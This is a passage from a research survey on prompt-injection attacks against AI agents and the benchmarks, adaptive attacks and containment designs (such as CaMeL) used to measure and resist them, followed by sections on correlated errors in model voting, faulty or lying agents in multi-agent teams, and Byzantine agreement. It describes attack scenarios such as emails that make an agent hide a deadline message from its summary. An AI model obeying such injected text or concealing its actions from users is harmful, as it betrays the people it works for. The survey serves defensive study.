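Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo* to measure how often this happens. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own data, tools, user tasks and attacker's goals:

| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
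| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal in the same environment, which gives 629 security tests. A later version has over 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In each test, the hostile text sits where an outsider could have put it, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the simulated mailbox or bank account for what the agent did. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too.

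They report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of the security tests in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of the security tests in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that did nothing at all would have a perfect attack success rate of 0%, and only the other two measures would reveal that it was useless. One of the models in the original tests came fairly close to this:

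| Model (2024) | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Command R+ failed at three quarters of its users' tasks and probably failed at many of the attackers' tasks for the same reason, which would help explain why it looks the safest. Of the three measures, only utility under attack shows how much attacks disrupt a model's work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 27 points of utility when attacks were present, so an attacker who only wanted to disrupt its work would often have succeeded.

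Tests of a defence should also measure how many user tasks the agent still completes. In *CT0* (2026), a filter that looks for fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks on an agent, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 user tasks with the filter, compared with 42 without it.

### Results for models of 2026

Some newer models resist AgentDojo's standard attack almost completely. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports that the attack failed in all 20 banking tests on each of two current models, though with so few tests the true success rate could be as high as 14%. Others are still easy to hijack. Granite4.1-30B, for example, obeyed the hidden instructions in about half of the fault-free runs that Rubey and colleagues counted.

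The large developers now report results on harder tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the figures for Anthropic's Claude models, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives those for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
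| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, attacks in outside content | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests, attacks typed in the chat | 0.05% |

The two companies' figures don't show which model is safer, because the tests differ. The results also depend on whether the developer's other safeguards were switched on. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*, attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded about 31% of the time without those safeguards.

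A low success rate for single attempts is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers got through to that older model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last two rates would have been 38% and 99%. The measured rate rose more slowly, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

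Gray Swan, a security firm, also runs public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models released by 2025. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, attackers had to use a marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

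Every model failed against some attacks, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks kept accumulating at a steady pace, so the participants didn't seem to be running out of them. They could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages real attackers usually lack. Gray Swan has since run new rounds of the competition, up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

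### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates security

AgentDojo's standard attack uses the same wording every time, except for a few names and the goal. A developer can train a model or a filter to recognize that wording without making it better at recognizing hostile instructions in general. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against judging a defence only by the attacks they supplied. Tests of image classifiers had already shown the need for adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat the particular defence being tested.

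Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied that lesson to 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get past the developer's limits. The researchers used automated methods that revised each attack based on earlier results, and also held a competition with more than 500 participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

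On AgentDojo, the results for three of them were:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 2% | 96% |

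The four filters did little better, with attacks getting past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The human participants were still the strongest attackers. Together they succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

These are worst-case figures. The attackers had plenty of computing time, and when testing filters they could see how confident the filter was. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, simulated a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place, sees only whether an attack worked and gets six rounds of revision. Against agents based on GPT-4o-mini, the attack success rates were:

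| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI (filter) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits the agent's actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Attack success rates against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28% to 71% as the attackers got stronger, although the 71% was also measured on a different model. An attack success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

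In tests that use a fixed attack, a defence can also seem to work because the model itself resists the attack. The standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would appear highly effective.

How often an attack succeeds also depends on how much the user's request leaves to outside text. Ma and colleagues divided the tasks into three kinds on this basis. Some requests specify everything, and others name the action but leave details, such as the amount of a bill, to a document. In the most open kind, the user asks the agent to do whatever a to-do list on a web page says, so the agent can't easily reject instructions it finds there. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, the fixed attack succeeded on 87.5% of the most open tasks, compared with 43.3% and 63.9% for the other two kinds.

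### Training the model to resist

Developers can train models to ignore injected instructions. Such training leaves the agent free to plan as it goes, and the low rates for the newest models suggest that the training helps a great deal. Willison (2026) agrees that it seems to make attacks much harder, but still advises against systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

Willison was commenting on a test in which 6,000 attempts had failed. Those failures don't rule out a success by someone with a better method. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which jumped from 2% to 96%, shows how misleading a low rate can be.

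### CaMeL, step by step

The alternative is to build the system so that untrusted text can't determine its actions. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using one model that plans and controls the tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. This would keep the pizza lunch out of Alice's calendar, but the untrusted text could still make the reading model return Carol's address.

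Google DeepMind's CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), published in 2025, addresses that gap by recording where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Willison describe how it works. For Alice's request, the steps would be:

1. The planning model sees the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
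2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it untrusted.
3. The reading model receives the email and must return an email address. It can't call a tool or send a message to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels the address untrusted as well, because it came from an untrusted email. These labels, called capabilities, also record who may read each value.
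5. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a policy, a rule written in code. The policy might allow messages to known contacts and ask Alice to approve any other address.

The prankster can't add the lunch, because the program has no step that changes the calendar and nothing in the email can add one. If Carol is a stranger, the policy blocks the reminder to her address or requires Alice's approval, but if Carol is a trusted contact, the policy would let the reminder go to her.

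*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) states the guarantee formally for a mathematical model of such systems, with CaMeL as an example. Let $q$ be the trusted request, $u$ the untrusted data and $T(q,u)$ any value that the system still labels as trusted. Then, roughly, for any other untrusted data $u'$,

$$T(q,u)=T(q,u').$$

Changing the email can't change anything that counts as trusted, however it is worded. Like a certificate for an image classifier, this guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers thought of. But it requires correct labels and sensible policies, and a bug in the real interpreter could break it.

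Copying only part of CaMeL's design may lose the benefit. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a gate based on CaMeL's policies, but without its separate reading model, on agents that type commands into a computer. The gate made no measurable difference to how often attacks succeeded.

### The cost in completed tasks

CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks, but estimates of how much useful work remains vary widely:

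| Source | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original CaMeL results, as cited by Tallam and Miller | Not given | 67% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0% (0 of 629) | 30% (29 of 97) |
| *Kairos* | 0.2% to 0.4% | About 40% |

The first figure comes from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). The others come from tests reported in *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) by developers of competing defences, who have little reason to get the best performance out of CaMeL. However, two separate teams found a similar loss.

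Part of the gap may come from how the testers described the tools. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before anyone has seen it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that AgentDojo's standard descriptions don't specify the output's format, so researchers have to add it for CaMeL to work reasonably well. Different planning models and policies could also change the result.

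Some losses come from the design itself. If Alice asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address, the planning model can't write the program, because the actions are in text it isn't allowed to read. Other agents are easiest to hijack on open-ended requests like this one. CaMeL is also slower. Tallam and Miller estimate that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that a task involving ten emails could take more than ten seconds.

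Ma and colleagues provide the fairest comparison because they tested ten defences on the same five models. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced benign utility the most on four of the five. Progent, a looser system that restricts which tools an agent may call for a given task, reduced benign utility by at most seven points, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against it 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. That may be too often for an agent that can make payments, though CaMeL's loss of utility would be hard to justify for an agent that only sorts a reading list.

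### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

CaMeL controls the agent's actions, but an attacker may only want to change what the user reads. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing whose hidden text could fool the model reading it into ranking that hotel first. The user might then book the hotel without the agent taking any forbidden action.

CaMeL also treats everything the user types as trusted, including hostile text that somebody has tricked the user into pasting. Tallam and Miller add that information can leak indirectly. If the number of times a program fetches a web page equals a secret number, the page's owner can learn that number by counting the visits, even though the program never sends it.

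Somebody also has to write and update the policies. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking for approval and users start to click "yes" without reading. Tallam and Miller suggest requiring less approval for actions that are easy to reverse.

CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, which makes it hard to express rules about a sequence of calls, such as a rule that an agent must obtain approval before disconnecting a computer from a company's network. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the entire program against such rules before any tool runs. If the program breaks one, CaMeLoT sends the planning model a description of the problem, and the model can try again.

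Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are the hardest case. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

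An attacker couldn't add a step to these programs, but misleading images on a page could push the agent into the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Policies are little help because the same click may close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. The researchers tried cross-checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model, but these checks only make an attack less likely to work.

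### Limiting the harm when the model errs

CaMeL is a form of containment. Its designers assume that the reading model will sometimes be fooled and try to keep its errors from causing harmful actions. Training mainly lowers the chance that an attack works, while containment limits what the attacker gains if it does. This difference matters most when an attacker can keep trying until an attack works.

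An agent can sometimes be contained without a second model. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, presents several designs by 11 researchers that prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. Another approach puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* blocked seven calls that the attacker wanted and the models attempted. A gateway like this can also stop some wrong actions that don't involve an attacker, such as those caused by a flipped bit in the model's weights.

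*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested containment in the worst case, where the attacker controls the model completely and can make it request any tool call. No private data leaked in any of AgentDojo's four environments. However, the test included only attacks that require a forbidden tool call, so it couldn't detect harm done through a misleading answer.

Limits on actions also block some legitimate ones. In the *aiAuthZ* tests, the strict list of approved payees reduced benign utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The list brought no measurable gain in that test because both models resisted every attack even without the gateway. It would help only against an attack that the models failed to resist.

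## Groups of models: majority votes and teams with a faulty member

A gateway that blocks forbidden actions can't detect when a permitted action is wrong. To guard against ordinary mistakes, developers can ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. As with other forms of redundancy, this works well only if the models tend to err on different questions.

### The arithmetic of a vote

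Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or all three of them err, which happens with probability

$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.028.$$

Now suppose that half of each model's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a false claim that they all learned from the same website. All three are then wrong together on 5% of questions. On the other 95%, each errs independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is wrong with probability

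$$0.05+0.95\left(3\times0.053^2\times0.947+0.053^3\right)\approx0.058.$$

The vote removes 72% of the errors when the models' errors are independent, but only 42% when the models share half of their errors. In the second case, adding more models can't bring the error rate below 5%.

Some correlated errors disappear in a larger majority vote. Suppose the models never err on the easier half of the questions, and each has an independent 20% chance of erring on each question in the harder half. Their errors are correlated because they all fall in the harder half, but each model is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so the majority's error rate approaches zero as more models are added.

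| Models voting | Independent errors | Half of the errors shared by all | Errors only on harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 2.9% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which a shared cause makes each member more likely to be wrong than right. That share is 5% in the third column and zero in the last.

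Researchers often summarize correlated errors as a number of "effective" votes. If the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$, then $n$ members are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten. The formula describes how much the vote share fluctuates, so it can't show by itself whether a larger committee would eventually get the right answer.

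Asking one model repeatedly has the same problem. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, calculates that eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Giving each attempt a different problem-solving strategy didn't help.

### Independently written programs

Engineers had already tried this kind of redundancy with ordinary software. In N-version programming, several people or teams write programs from the same specification, and a voting program compares the outputs. The Airbus A310's wing-flap control system used two versions. Calculations of the benefit assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

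Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random cases. An older, heavily tested program supplied the correct results.

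Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent for these angles, but rounding makes their results differ in borderline cases. Drawing students from two universities did not prevent shared mistakes, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

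Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described it inaccurately. They had tested only one small problem, and they concluded that voting might still work but would be less reliable than the theory predicted.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, whereas 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

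Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A single program failed in 387 cases on average and a group in 131, while 68% of the groups never failed. The other 5,452 groups must have averaged about 416 failures each, more than the average single program. A group can fail only where at least two of its members do, so these groups failed in nearly all of the same 429 cases. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed in about 0.3 cases.

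The two teams used the same specification but disagree about what caused the shared faults. Knight and Leveson thought none came from the specification's wording. Ron and colleagues trace many of theirs to parts of it that are ambiguous or especially hard. If ambiguity is the cause, a clearer specification would improve every program, whereas adding programs to the vote would often repeat the same misreading.

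### How often language models share a wrong answer

Two models can be wrong on the same multiple-choice question and still choose different answers, in which case a third model that is right may win the vote. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They used the published answers from two leaderboards:

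| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm (Stanford University) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with people's ratings. Again, the models tended to err in the same direction.

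A statistical analysis of the pairs linked shared errors to company, base architecture and accuracy. On Hugging Face, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. On Helm, it was only 2.2 points higher for two models from the same company. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was higher by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm.

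Choosing models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of the problem, and choosing the most accurate ones may make it worse. Some pairs, surprisingly, almost always gave the same wrong answer when both models erred. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

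The effect of accuracy could come partly from the questions, because accurate models fail mostly on hard ones, and some of those may have one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equally plausible. The analysis also records only whether two models share an architecture, so it doesn't show how much a vote would gain from adding, say, a state-space model to a group of transformers.

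Two papers from 2026 confirm that models often make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged about 1,000 items, and their votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent votes.

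A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote could still be useful where nobody has tested which model is best.

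*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for numerical estimates and found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs. This needn't contradict the leaderboard results. Fifteen models make only 105 pairs, compared with more than 60,000 on Hugging Face, so a modest family effect could easily go unnoticed.

A group can also require more than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) used votes from 28 models to choose a threshold based on whether accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one does more harm. A stricter threshold does little against errors that all the models share. In the example with three models, a unanimity rule would still accept wrong answers on 5% of questions.

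### Teams with one faulty agent

In a vote, the models work separately. In a team, one agent's output is often another's input, so a mistake can spread. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty at a time and measured the effect on the team's results. They did this in two ways:

- **AutoTransform** rewrites an agent's instructions so that it keeps its role but makes mistakes that are hard to notice.
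- **AutoInject** leaves the agent alone and changes its messages, by default putting errors into 20% of the lines of every message.

The researchers tested six existing team designs, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

| Structure | How the agents work | Designs tested | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Several propose or discuss answers under a higher-level agent | MAD, AgentVerse | 5.5% |
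| Flat | They exchange messages as equals | Camel, SPP | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | MetaGPT, Self-collaboration | 23.7% |

This order was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors. The sizes of the losses are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchical teams.

Structure may not fully explain the ranking. Self-collaboration and SPP did only the programming tasks, where faulty agents caused the largest average loss, 22.6% compared with 4.7% in translation. Neither of the hierarchical designs specialized in programming, so the mix of tasks could have favoured them.

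The hierarchical teams also had more redundancy. In MAD, two agents debate and a third judges, so the judge usually sees an alternative to the faulty agent's answer. In the linear teams, an agent tested the program at the end, but only one agent had written it, so there was no other version to compare it with. Having a second answer to compare may matter more than having a checker.

Which agent is faulty may also matter. In the hierarchical designs, the researchers corrupted a debater or a problem-solver and left the judge alone. In two of the other designs, Camel and MetaGPT, they also corrupted the agent that assigns the work. Camel's programming score was 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer. With 164 programming problems, either difference could be due to chance, but both suggest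 that a hierarchy may be weaker when the faulty agent is near the top.

Some errors improved the results. When AutoInject put an obvious mistake into a program, another agent sometimes asked for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older bug. Subtler errors did more harm. In one case, an agent noticed a bug in some code but accepted the same code once it had a comment marking the bug as fixed.

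Huang, Zhou and colleagues then combined two remedies: they told every agent to challenge the work it received, and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. Self-collaboration had scored 76.2 on programming without faults and 43.3 with an agent altered by AutoTransform. The remedies raised the lower score to 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss. However, the inspector was never faulty, and in a real team it might make the same mistakes as the other agents. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

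### Ordinary mistakes in 260 team configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied the mistakes that agents make when nobody has deliberately introduced a fault. It compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same total computing budget.

| Arrangement | How outputs are combined | Tasks completed | "Error amplification" |
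|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Not needed | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | Joined together without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate as equals | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns and checks work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus direct discussion | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. It can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as many tasks, since a single agent already failed more than half. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralized teams failed about as often as a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for other factors, such as efficiency, error amplification had no significant effect on performance.

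In the independent teams, a program joined the agents' outputs without a vote, so the poor result is not evidence against majority voting. Because the budget was fixed, each agent in a team also had less computation than a single agent did.

Results varied by task much more than these averages suggest. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate investigations, centralized teams did 81% better than a single agent. On crafting tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, centralized teams did 50% worse than a single agent and independent teams did 70% worse.

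Kim, Gu and colleagues found better results in teams whose agents compared or checked one another's work, as did Huang, Zhou and colleagues. Their agreement is limited, because an independent team is different from a linear one, and only one of the studies introduced faults deliberately. Neither tested a centralized team with a faulty coordinator. Most of the tasks were also short and had a result the researchers could score, so the studies don't show how an error would spread through a project lasting weeks.

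*From Spark to Fire* (2026) studied how errors spread by planting a false statement in the instructions of a team's first agent. In linear teams, one agent after another adopted the statement. More capable models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that large models reached almost complete consensus and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent.

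### Agreement when some members lie

A team that relies on a coordinator fails if the coordinator does. Without one, the members have to reach a decision by exchanging messages, and a faulty member may tell different things to different colleagues. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), showed how many members such a group needs. If up to $f$ of them may lie arbitrarily and messages carry no signatures, agreement is possible only if the number of members $n$ satisfies

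$$n\ge 3f+1.$$

One liar therefore requires a group of at least four, two require seven and three require ten.

A team of three cannot reliably agree on an order if even one member may lie. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second reports hearing "retreat". If the second lieutenant is lying, the first must obey the loyal commander and attack. If the commander is lying and really sent "retreat" to the second, the first lieutenant receives exactly the same messages and so must still attack. The second lieutenant has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from the first, and must retreat for the same reason. Any rule that makes the lieutenants obey a loyal commander therefore makes them disagree when a lying commander sends them conflicting orders.

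A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes on the order, and all of them follow the majority of the three versions they have:

- **If a lieutenant lies,** each loyal lieutenant has two correct versions of the order and at most one false one, so both obey the commander.
- **If the commander lies,** all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they received. They end up with the same three versions and make the same decision.

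The ordinary vote of three models can tolerate one faulty member because a trusted program receives each answer and counts it once. Krum, the method for combining gradients, also compares the workers' values in one place. Signatures help too, because a lieutenant can't misreport a signed order if nobody can forge or alter it. Loyal members can then agree however many traitors there are.

A group can agree on a wrong decision. Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a few traitors from making the group adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. Their formal conditions require loyal lieutenants to follow the same order, and to follow the commander's order if the commander is loyal, so lieutenants who all follow a loyal commander's mistaken order still meet both conditions.

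The bound also depends on how many members are faulty, and a shared misconception can affect nearly every member. A group of ten models could tolerate three that behave arbitrarily. But if the other seven follow the procedure and share the same wrong answer, the procedure will help them agree on it. In the study of nine judges, all nine models were wrong on the same 5% or so of the items, and no agreement procedure could have recovered the right answers to those items from their votes.

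### Tests of language models on agreement

The bound shows that a suitable procedure exists, but language models that talk freely may not follow it. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of Qwen3 models try to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent started with a random number, and any of these was an acceptable final answer. The agents had up to 50 rounds to propose numbers, explain their proposals and vote on whether to stop.

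Without any liars, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the model with 14 billion weights and 15.8% for the one with 8 billion. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Merely mentioning that liars might be present reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Adding liars to a group of eight honest agents made agreement even rarer. A single liar was enough to have this effect, although one is well within the theoretical bound. The liars seldom got the group to accept an invalid result, and most failed runs reached the time limit. Berdoz and colleagues also made the liars weaker than the theory allows by requiring each to send the same message to everyone.

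Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a remedy on a similar game with a 3-billion-weight Llama model. To guard against up to $f$ liars, a program removes the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest proposals before each honest agent sees them. With 15 honest agents and two liars, agreement rose from 10% of runs to 100% at one setting. When the program allowed for six liars and there were none, agreement still rose from 60% to 100%, so part of the benefit came from narrowing the range of proposals.

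Each of these percentages comes from ten runs, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. The liars didn't know about the filter, and they had instructions to push towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes proposals. Anand and Pappas note that a better liar could choose numbers within the honest range. Today's leading models are much more capable than the small ones in these tests and may well agree more reliably.

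Ordinary software can exchange and count the models' proposals exactly, so the models don't need to run the agreement procedure themselves. Using it would prevent many of the stalled runs, but it wouldn't make the proposals more accurate. Accuracy didn't matter in either game, because no number was more correct than another.
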